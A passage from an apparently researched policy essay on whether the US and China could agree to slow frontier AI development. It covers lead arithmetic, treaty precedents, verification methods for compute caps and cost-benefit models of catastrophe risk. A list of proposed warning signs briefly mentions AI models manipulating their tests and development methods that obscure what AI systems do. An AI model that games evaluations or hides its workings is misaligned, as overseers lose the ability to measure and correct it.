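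They concede that an intelligence explosion could still produce a large lead. Progress could then speed up while the gap in months stayed the same. If the frontier moved four times as fast as it does now, a seven-month lead would amount to about 33 points on Epoch AI's index instead of 8, which is more than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Someone who expects such acceleration soon has good reason to value a few months highly, although it would also leave less time to notice that a system was becoming dangerous.

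Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that AI matters for national security but attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that countries should drop safety rules in order to win. He argues that it makes sense only if three things are true:

- A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow development enough to matter.
- Being first brings more security than hasty development takes away.

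He cites results from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, as evidence against a lasting lead. The best American model's advantage there fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He attributes the drop to falling costs, openly released models and researchers who change jobs. He also thinks American export controls pushed Chinese developers to get more out of fewer chips.

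Later measurements only partly support Abiri. Chinese companies match each American model within months, but American companies have usually released a better one by then, so the United States has kept its lead for years. Abiri is right that a state can't expect one sprint to put it permanently ahead. But because rivals copy so quickly, a leader that stopped alone would soon lose its position.

His argument about the cost of rules also applies to some limits better than others. He thinks clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and compares them to the environmental standards that encouraged companies to develop electric cars. That is plausible for audits and incident reports. A cap on training also removes uncertainty, but it does so by making the next model illegal, which would deter investment in it.

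### How far a leader can slow down alone

Amodei tried to reconcile a slowdown with American leadership in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which began the argument he continued in November. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then seeking global cooperation. Under his plan, companies in democracies could slow down only as far as the lead over China allowed.

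If both countries would otherwise progress at the same speed, a country with a lead of *L* months that slows to a fraction *f* of its normal speed loses 1 − *f* months of its lead every month, so the lead lasts *L*/(1 − *f*) months. With a seven-month lead, American companies could stop for seven months or work at half speed for 14 before China caught up. Either way, they would then be seven months behind their own schedule. A lead of this size couldn't provide an extra year for safety research without China's cooperation.

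A complying state could also try to slow its rival. If tighter chip controls cut Chinese progress by a fifth, American companies could work a fifth more slowly for as long as the controls held and keep their lead. If they carried on at full speed, a seven-month lead would double to about 14 months in three years, but the longer lead would help only if they eventually used it to slow down.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that stricter controls would make the United States comfortable with a slower pace. People in Washington told Qian that they would help, but none could say how large a lead would be enough. American policy seems to assume that a larger lead is always better. Qian thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological, because people keep finding new signs that China is catching up, such as its ambitions or resources, even though tests consistently show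 it behind. Unless a figure is agreed in advance, a government can put off a slowdown forever by saying it must get ahead first. It could avoid this by committing to start a pause once the measured lead reached, for example, nine months, and to end the pause if the lead fell below four.

### A three-month pause

How much a leading country loses by pausing depends heavily on what its rival does. In the table, the leader is assumed to start six months ahead, and each country normally makes one month of progress per month.

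| During the three months | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country pauses | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| The leader pauses alone | 0 | 3 months | 3 months |
| The leader pauses alone, and the rival speeds up by half because catching up is easier | 0 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 6 months |
| Both promise to pause, but the rival secretly works at half speed | 0 | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |
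| Both agree not to go beyond the leader's present level | 0 | 3 months | 3 months |

If a country with an estimated six-month lead pauses alone for three months, it loses half its lead and regains it only if it later works faster than its rival. If its true lead was four months, only one would remain. If both countries pause, the leader keeps its whole lead, whatever its size, although each waits three months longer for better AI. If the rival cheats by working at half speed, the leader loses half as much of its lead as it would by pausing alone, provided it discovers the cheating by the end of the pause.

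As the last row shows, the leader can lose as much under a mutual limit as it would by pausing alone. A rule against building anything better than today's best model stops the country that built that model from advancing but lets the other catch up. If the rule lasted six months, the lead would be gone.

Compute thresholds can have the same effect. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, an American model, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took perhaps 1.5 × 10^25. The compute part of Stauffacher's threshold starts at 10^26. Grok 4's developer has already passed that level, but Alibaba could use almost seven times as much compute as it did for Qwen3-Max before reaching it. Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 is lower than the compute used for either model, so it would stop both companies from training a successor on a similar scale and would therefore protect the American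 lead better.

A pause by one country could also weaken defence against hackers. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. During it, defenders can use the best closed models before criminals get open ones that are nearly as good and have no effective safeguards. If American companies paused for three months while Chinese companies kept releasing open models, defenders would lose up to three months of that time. A joint pause would give them three more months to repair their systems with the models they already had.

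### Benefits delayed and benefits kept

Even a limit that left the lead unchanged would delay the benefits of new AI systems. A short pause would only postpone most of them. For example, a company might get a better design tool in April instead of January. But some losses would be permanent, such as when a patient dies before a delayed treatment is discovered.

The cost to the economy depends on how much growth the forbidden systems would have brought. If better AI raised annual growth from 3% to 4%, a three-month delay would leave output about 0.25% lower in every later year than without the delay, and a ten-year delay would leave it about 9% lower. If better AI raised growth to 50% a year, as in one year of the AI 2040 scenario, even a three-month delay would leave output about 9% lower. People should therefore expect a brief pause to be expensive only if they expect AI to transform the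 economy.

These calculations cover only what new frontier systems would add. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, companies could still use existing models, which many have barely begun to do. A hospital could spend years connecting a 2026 model to its records and training its staff. Companies could also make the model more reliable by building ordinary software around it, without training a new model near the cap.

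Existing abilities also usually become cheaper. Abiri reports that between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). AISI found that on hacking tasks both models could solve reliably, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6, an older American model, cost $15.17. A strict cap would slow this decline, because some of the savings come from newly trained models. Training GLM-4.7, an earlier model from GLM-5.2's developer, took more than four times as much computation as Scher and colleagues would allow. Their proposed ban on some research could also block better algorithms. Prices would probably keep falling, though, because engineers would still have improved chips and cheaper ways of running old models.

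If training were paused, data centre owners could still use their chips to serve more customers, but investors who paid for those centres in the hope of a much better model would lose money. Most of these losses would fall on the United States, which attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion, according to Abiri. Even an agreement that treated both countries equally could therefore face much more opposition in Washington than in Beijing.

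### Byrd-Hagel and the Montreal Protocol

American senators made the competitiveness objection to climate limits in July 1997, five months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol. The Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. It opposed any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would require new cuts from rich countries without also setting specific limits for developing countries in the same period.

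The resolution was not binding, but a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote. The Kyoto Protocol set no limits for developing countries, including China. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

An AI treaty that took effect only once China joined would meet the senators' first condition. A national ban on superintelligence would not, and a threshold that stopped American companies years before Chinese ones might not either. The second condition would be harder to meet, because a cap could harm the American economy even if China complied fully.

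China's absence would also damage an AI treaty more than a climate treaty. Each tonne of carbon dioxide that a country avoids emitting reduces warming a little, even if China emits more. But if the danger is one uncontrolled superintelligence, American restraint may achieve almost nothing while a Chinese company builds it. However, an AI agreement needs far fewer participants to be useful, because only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, whereas a climate treaty has to change how billions of people heat their homes and travel.

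The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that did not join. Its parties agreed to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties, then to stop exporting to them. They also agreed to bar non-parties' products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A factory that moved to a non-party to escape the limits would therefore lose most of its customers. Non-parties could avoid the restrictions by showing that they met the limits. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, later, a fund paid for by richer countries to cover their added costs. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

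Parties to an AI agreement could copy this by refusing to sell chips to outsiders and refusing to buy AI services from them. The second measure would partly address the fear that investors and engineers would leave, since a company that moved abroad could no longer sell to the countries it had left. It would work best against a small country that needed access to American and Chinese markets. It would be much weaker against China, which has a huge market of its own and could retaliate. Open models would also be harder to keep out than refrigerators, because customs officers can't easily stop someone from downloading them.

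The Montreal Protocol also required states to give up less. Chemical companies could develop substitutes, so people kept their refrigerators, and the American government expected the health benefits to exceed the costs even if the United States acted alone. A banned frontier model has no comparable substitute, though a narrower system might do some of its work. The protocol could give poorer countries ten extra years to comply because they used little of the chemicals at first and the damage built up slowly. If China had ten extra years to comply with an AI cap, it could overtake the United States long before the cap applied to it.

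## Whether compliance could be checked

The competitiveness and sovereignty objections conflict over verification, which means checking that other parties are keeping an agreement. The United States and China each want to see exactly what the other is doing, because they fear falling behind, but they also want foreigners to see as little as possible, because they guard their sovereignty. If American inspectors could examine every large data centre in China, Chinese inspectors would expect to examine those in Texas and Virginia.

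Inspections that show whether a country is complying can also reveal secrets that other countries could use against it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. It is worst when inspectors have to see secrets unrelated to the agreement. Saddam Hussein, for example, obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century avoided the problem because no country could hide a fleet it was building. AI is harder to check than ships because a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing.

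Inspectors would also have to establish that a state has no secret AI project. A state can prove that it has a powerful AI system by demonstrating it, but it has no equally simple way to prove that it lacks one. Inspectors therefore usually start with a state's declarations and look for omissions. The world has a finite number of AI chips, so every chip inspectors account for leaves fewer for a secret project.

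### Counting and locating chips

Most proposals focus on chips because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, ASML, makes all the most advanced chip-printing machines, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new chip and follow it to a monitored data centre. Setting up these inspections would require political agreement more than new technology. The inspectors would learn how many chips each country was buying, which is sensitive, but very little about its AI models.

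Existing chips are harder to find. Using mostly public information, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. It looked only for large sites, and a treaty body could do better because governments would have to declare their chips. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

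The United States already needs to know where exported chips end up. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate methods that it could introduce within about a year. These are their ratings for five ways of locating chips:

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Not invasive |
| Inspecting data centres by remote video | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during setup |
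| Asking owners at short notice to return particular chips | High | Relatively invasive |
| Visiting data centres | High | Invasive |
| Timing a chip's replies to trusted servers | High | Not invasive |

Among checks that use documents, video or visits, the more intrusive ones work better, as expected. Timing is an exception because it can show roughly where a chip is without revealing anything about the chip's work. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. The method uses security features that some chips already have, but it can't track chips during shipping or storage.

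These ratings may be too optimistic for a treaty. Export checks mostly face smugglers, whereas a treaty's inspectors might face a government. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before anyone could rely on them to report their own location. Export checks also apply only to chips that Americans have sold abroad, while a treaty would require the United States to accept the same checks at home.

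Armed forces may refuse to reveal even the rough location of their data centres, especially after the attacks on data centres in the Gulf. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in containers. Inspectors could check one and then monitor it remotely without knowing where the armed forces had taken it.

### Inspecting data centres

In an ordinary inspection, the owner first hands over a floor plan and a list of serial numbers. Inspectors then visit, compare a random sample of chips with the list and perhaps install cameras. They can find out whether chips are missing or the site holds more than its owner declared. They also see the building's layout, capacity and security, which would interest a foreign intelligence service.

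*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections "currently deployable", but warns that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It cites earlier research that found the strictest kind of audit, which includes destroying sample chips to test them, not yet feasible. Even the United States lacks the staff to carry out ordinary inspection visits widely. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the agency that enforces US export controls has a small budget and outdated technology, and the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap.

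Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible for many AI agreements, even soon, though most of the methods they describe need years of research. In the meantime, they say, physical access can often make up for the missing technology. A government that wanted an agreement next year could let foreign inspectors into its data centres, but if it wanted to protect its secrets, it might have to wait for better tools.

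### Checking what the chips were used for

Counting chips doesn't show whether they are training a new model or running an old one. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the owner logs everything the chips do and inspectors check parts of the log by rerunning the work on computers that both sides trust. If the log is accurate, the inspectors add up the chip time it doesn't account for. The data centre passes if that time is too short for a forbidden training run.

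Compliance is much harder to check with a low cap. At 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 H100 chips perform about 1.2 × 10^27 operations a year. A run at Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP would take only 0.08% of that, so to rule one out, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of the chips' time. A run at 10^26, where Stauffacher's threshold starts, would take 8%.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a formula for how many checks this requires. If a fraction *p* of the entries in a log is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false entry with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The formula assumes that all entries are the same size and that inspectors recognise every false one they check. To have a 96% chance of finding one, inspectors would need about 4,000 checks if 0.08% of entries were false,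 but only 39 if 8% were. A stricter cap requires detecting a smaller fraction of false entries, so it needs more intrusive inspection as well as a greater sacrifice of capability.

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical instead of looking for them afterwards. Training requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering a user's question in text requires little exchange. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. This would probably take only small changes to existing equipment, but it would become less reliable as developers learned to train models over slower connections.

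Other tools would let inspectors check secret data without seeing it. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from several organisations. Each could trust the result without seeing the others' data. Harack thinks this technology is good enough for commercial models but would not trust it with state secrets, because its designers didn't build it to withstand an attack by a country like the United States or China.

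Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would record a fingerprint of all the data entering or leaving a data centre. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, which can later be used to prove that the data hasn't changed without revealing its contents. Inspectors would hold the fingerprints while the owner kept the data. Inspectors could later pick some fingerprints and ask the owner to submit the matching data to a secure computer for checking. The device would not find undeclared data centres. It is only a design so far, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

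Monitoring features built into new AI chips would take longer, and Harack and colleagues expect several years to pass before such chips make up a meaningful share of the world's supply. Nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a Chinese buyer of an American chip couldn't be sure that its monitoring feature did nothing else. Separate devices attached to the network could instead use simpler chips that the two countries made or tested together.

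Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing but could after about five years of serious effort. They sound more pessimistic than Scher and Thiergart, mainly because they assume that states will insist on protecting their secrets. The two reports are not independent, since Aaron Scher worked on both and on the MIRI draft.

Harack and colleagues are least hopeful about checking AI in weapons, where they expect only "limited" verification even after five years. The American and Chinese leaders reportedly agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and this limit, though the easiest to agree on, is therefore among the hardest to check.

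### Intelligence and whistleblowers

States can also watch each other without permission. Satellites can spot a data centre's cooling equipment, and spies and intercepted messages can reveal projects that a government hasn't declared. These methods already exist and don't require any state to admit foreign inspectors. But a government may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing its sources, which makes it harder to persuade other countries that a state has cheated.

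Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. At 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would take about three days to reach Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP and almost ten months to reach Stauffacher's threshold of 10^26. Satellites would therefore be much more useful for enforcing Stauffacher's threshold.

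Employees know things that satellites can't detect. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking many kinds of claims, including how a company trains its models and how many chips a factory makes. Employees may also reveal trade secrets unrelated to the treaty. States could set up these programmes quickly, but Harack and colleagues don't think people are reliable enough to be an agreement's main safeguard. The programmes would probably also work better in the United States than in China, where whistleblowers have less protection.

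A ban on some AI research would depend heavily on such sources, because researchers can develop ideas with little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could review training on monitored chips for new methods, but says this can't rule out progress in secret data centres. The review would also show inspectors the algorithms that companies most want to protect.

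### Why better algorithms make checking harder

Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so AI could become far more capable even if inspectors perfectly enforced a fixed cap on computation. If the parties kept lowering the cap to compensate, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. On the trend Scher and colleagues cite, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and about 40 in five. Inspectors can find a building that houses 10,000 chips by satellite, but 40 chips would fit in a rack or two in an ordinary office.

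Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce extinction risks, divide verification into three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to become impossible first. But if every new chip went into a monitored site, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. An early agreement would be easier to check than a later one because fewer chips would have spread. Governments that wait for less intrusive tools may have more chips to look for by the time the tools are ready. Koopmanschap and Barten consider whether the methods are technically possible, but not whether states would accept them.

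### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Disputes over inspection have stopped one attempt to control a new technology. In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. A new authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, inspect the rest and report violators for punishment that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

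The Soviet Union said the authority would interfere in its internal affairs, and it refused to give up its veto over punishment. It proposed banning and destroying nuclear weapons first and arranging the controls afterwards. The Americans insisted on inspections before they disarmed, which the Soviets would not accept while only the Americans had the bomb. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

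An AI agreement could get stuck in the same way. The United States might refuse to stop training until inspectors were working in China, while China might refuse to admit them as long as American companies were still training models. But the United States leads in AI by only months and has no monopoly, so the two countries could more easily start inspections and limits on the same day.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, offers a more encouraging precedent. According to Harack and colleagues, states agreed to it only after they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. Any member can ask for a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. Under a procedure called "managed access", the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit chemical tests to checking for banned substances. If it keeps inspectors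 out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying.

A similar rule for AI might let a computer report to inspectors only whether a training run had exceeded the cap. That would work for a numerical limit but not for a ban on research "towards superintelligence", because there is no equivalent measurement for that. The convention's record is also mixed. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to declared sites, but no member asked for a challenge inspection in the first 25 years. International investigators concluded that Syria's air force kept using chemical weapons after the country joined in 2013.

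The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. Harack and colleagues explain that great powers accepted this partly because they didn't think secret violations would seriously threaten them. In 1995, governments began negotiating a protocol to strengthen compliance. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying it would put national security and confidential business information at risk without making it easier to tell whether other countries were complying. The negotiations collapsed.

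The American government objected both that the visits would expose too much about its own laboratories and that they would reveal too little about other countries'. Both complaints are especially likely in biology because the same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons, so inspectors have to look into ordinary companies. AI has the same difficulty, since the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. But AI is easier to check for now, because frontier training still takes thousands of specialised chips, while a biological weapons laboratory can be small. Better algorithms are reducing this advantage.

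The Soviet Union helped create the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no verification system, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation but had no right to inspect, and the Soviet Union could veto any investigation by the Security Council.

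Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. This strongly supports the fear that a great power might sign a ban and break it for years. It also shows how valuable an insider can be and how late one may come forward. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, but it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A state without superintelligence might have no such fallback.

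### Agreed warning signs

Governments might accept checks more easily if an agreement restricted AI only when danger was approaching. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and on which development steps would slow down or pause when those signs appeared. The signs could include:

- AI systems rapidly taking over more AI research
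- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in computing use
- development methods that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

The proposal has an advantage over a permanent cap because people who disagree about the danger could still accept it. An official who thinks the risk is tiny should expect the limit to take effect rarely, if ever, while someone who fears a catastrophe would get a limit before it was too late. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) supports the idea that the major powers are starting to agree on the worst dangers, though senior American officials still play them down.

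But the checks might have to be more intrusive than those for a cap. Outsiders can estimate computing use, but most of the other signs that would trigger limits appear first inside companies. To know how much AI research a Chinese company had automated, American inspectors would have to examine its research records. The two governments could also disagree about whether a sign had appeared. And the limits would take effect when AI was close to giving someone a large advantage, which is when cheating would be most tempting.

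Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and to have consequences serious enough that keeping the agreement makes sense even without trust. Negotiators have accepted imperfect verification before. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the US secretary of state, who told the Senate in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" while defending a treaty that eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles.

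Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering and terrorist financing. She drew on that experience in an earlier article on AI governance, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026). FATF's standards are not a treaty. Its members review each other's laws and publish lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then become more cautious about doing business there. Chip sellers and cloud companies could become similarly cautious about countries that ignored AI warning signs. Like trade penalties, this would work better against small countries than against the United States or China.

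### Safety cooperation without a slowdown

The least demanding option is to cooperate on safety without limiting the pace of development. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that the United States can benefit from such cooperation without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. Both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, recommend that experts exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without making binding commitments or discussing export controls.

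Neither country would have to inspect the other, because neither would have promised to stop anything. Each would choose what to reveal, which answers most of the sovereignty objection, and could train whatever it liked, which answers the competitiveness objection. Openness would still conflict somewhat with security. Zhang and Du point out that a company that reports a failure helps everyone else but may show attackers where it is vulnerable. Harack and colleagues think states can already share knowledge of AI risks verifiably, provided the sender can tolerate some misuse of it.

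Cooperation of this kind could prevent accidents that happen because one side doesn't know what the other has learned. It would do much less about a company that knows its next model may be dangerous but trains it anyway because of competition.

The two countries could still use such cooperation to prepare for a stricter agreement. For example, their engineers could try out chip timing or traffic fingerprints together at an ordinary commercial data centre. Neither country would have to delay a model, and both would find out how much the other's inspectors could learn.

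## How to weigh the costs against the risk

A government that considers a limit on AI has to compare a possible catastrophe with a certain delay and a possible defeat. It can start with a break-even test. The limit is worth its cost if:

(fall in the probability of catastrophe) × (loss from catastrophe) > (cost of delay) + (chance that the limit fails) × (cost of falling behind)

The limit fails if a rival cheats or stays out and gets ahead. Suppose that falling behind costs 1 point, a catastrophe costs 10, the delay costs 0.1, and the limit has a 30% chance of failing. These values are invented. The right-hand side is then 0.1 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.4, so the limit must cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.4/10, or 4 percentage points. Halving or doubling one input at a time changes the answer as follows:

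| Input | Starting value | Required cut if the input is halved | Required cut if the input is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from catastrophe | 10 | 8 points | 2 points |
| Cost of delay | 0.1 | 3.5 points | 5 points |
| Chance of failure | 0.3 | 2.5 points | 7 points |
| Cost of falling behind | 1 | 2.5 points | 7 points |

The loss from catastrophe matters most, partly because people disagree about it so much. Someone who thinks defeat by China would be as bad as a catastrophe would set the loss at 1 and accept the limit only if it cut the risk by 40 percentage points, while someone who thinks human extinction is a thousand times as bad as defeat would accept it for a cut of 0.04 points.

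The chance of failure matters more than the table suggests, because a limit that fails probably doesn't make anyone much safer. If the limit cuts the risk only when it works, it must cut it by 5.7 points in that case, rather than 4. If the chance of failure doubles to 60%, the required cut rises to 17.5 points. But a country might fall behind even without a limit. If the chance of that is 20%, the limit adds only 10 percentage points, and the required cut in the original test drops from 4 points to 2.

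A limit also can't remove more risk than there is. Someone who puts the total risk at 3% should reject the limit in the example even if it would work perfectly. At 5%, the median in the AI Impacts survey, the limit would have to remove four-fifths of the risk to be worth adopting, and at the survey's mean of 16.2%, about a quarter.

### How much safety a delay buys

The fall in probability is the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on how quickly safety research progresses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that has to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month and reach each level of capability no more than a year late. At full speed, the company would take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of losing control on the way.

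The final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the rule allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the company used all its chips for safety work, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together would take about 17 months. The company has 30 months, including the permitted delay.

In Gan's solution, the company works only on safety at first and then repeats its original development plan. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after waiting a year, it could follow the plan with an eighth of its chips instead of half and use the rest for more safety research. Even if safety research were barely productive enough for this plan to meet both conditions, the risk would be 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

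With the invented values above, cutting the risk from 75% to 8% would easily justify the delay. But the 75% and the speed of safety research are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured either. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the model assumes, no plan could meet both conditions. Gan also reports the risk and the lost services separately, without converting one into the other.

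### What growth and longer lives are worth

Jones (2024), an economist at Stanford, does make that conversion in *The AI Dilemma*. In the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI system that raises living standards by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show what the answer depends on.

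Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction therefore costs about 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. At a 2% risk the cost is 12%, and society should stop at once.

Even if AI development carries only a 1% risk of extinction each year, society should stop it eventually, because people who are already rich care more about staying alive than about getting richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, society should continue for 40 years. People would then be 55 times as rich, but would have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling as income rises, society should stop after about four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk.

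Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone immediately or makes life better from then on. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. In the last two columns, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| How fast extra income loses its value | 10% growth | Unlimited income | 10% growth, longer lives | Unlimited income, longer lives |
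|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| Quickly | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| Very quickly | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When extra income adds much less to people's well-being as they get richer, even unlimited wealth justifies very little risk. Longer lives justify much more risk, because death from disease and death from AI are the same kind of loss. Opponents of limits therefore have a better argument from medical progress than from economic growth, provided that the progress depends on the AI systems a limit would forbid.

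Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned about the dangers of superintelligent AI, takes the medical argument much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Building it immediately rather than never would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%.

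Governments can also wait for safety research, as Jones acknowledges. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends Jones's model to include this option. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, he found that some pause was best in certain cases.

Bostrom's formula gives fairly short waits. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If researchers can halve it every year, the best choice is to wait about two and a half years and launch at a risk of 3.4%. If they can cut it by only a tenth each year, the best choice is to wait about eight months and launch at 18.6%, because deaths from ordinary causes during a longer wait would outweigh the extra safety.

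Bostrom thinks the most useful pause would come late, after developers had built a system they could study but before they released it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A permanent cap at 10^24 FLOP would stop developers long before that point. His reasoning fits better with another arrangement he mentions, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

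### Whose survival counts

These waits are short partly because Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. In his model, each of them has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year of delay. Humanity as a whole is much less likely to die out in a given year. If its chance of extinction from other causes were 0.1% a year, and its survival mattered far more than anything lost during the delay, the best wait by the same reasoning would be about 29 years instead of eight months. By then, the risk from AI would have fallen from 20% to just under 1%.

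Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, similarly concludes that risks of a few percent can be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk. An elderly leader might therefore want to launch a system that would be a very bad bet for later generations.

Bostrom accepts that his analysis is incomplete. In his introduction to the paper's LessWrong version, he writes that he originally planned to include the standpoint of minimising extinction risk but left it for future work. In the comments, a critic objected that the calculation assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems" and that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, said that he would not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible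 view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

However, concern for future people can favour more risk as well as less. When Jones gives the future more weight, the highest acceptable risk in exchange for unlimited income falls from 7.1% to 3.1% in the middle case. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the figure from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would live longer too. Better data can't settle whether to count those extra years, because that is a moral question.

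### Dangers that limits create

A limit could also cause catastrophes of its own. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, and three of them are especially serious for a treaty.

The first is war, which might start if one party accused another of cheating, or if the members attacked an outsider's data centre, wrongly believing it was close to superintelligence. The second is a lasting concentration of power. An organisation that could find and stop forbidden AI work anywhere would need strong surveillance powers, which a later government could use for other purposes. The organisation might also make a temporary ban permanent, since there would be no country outside its reach to show what everyone else was missing.

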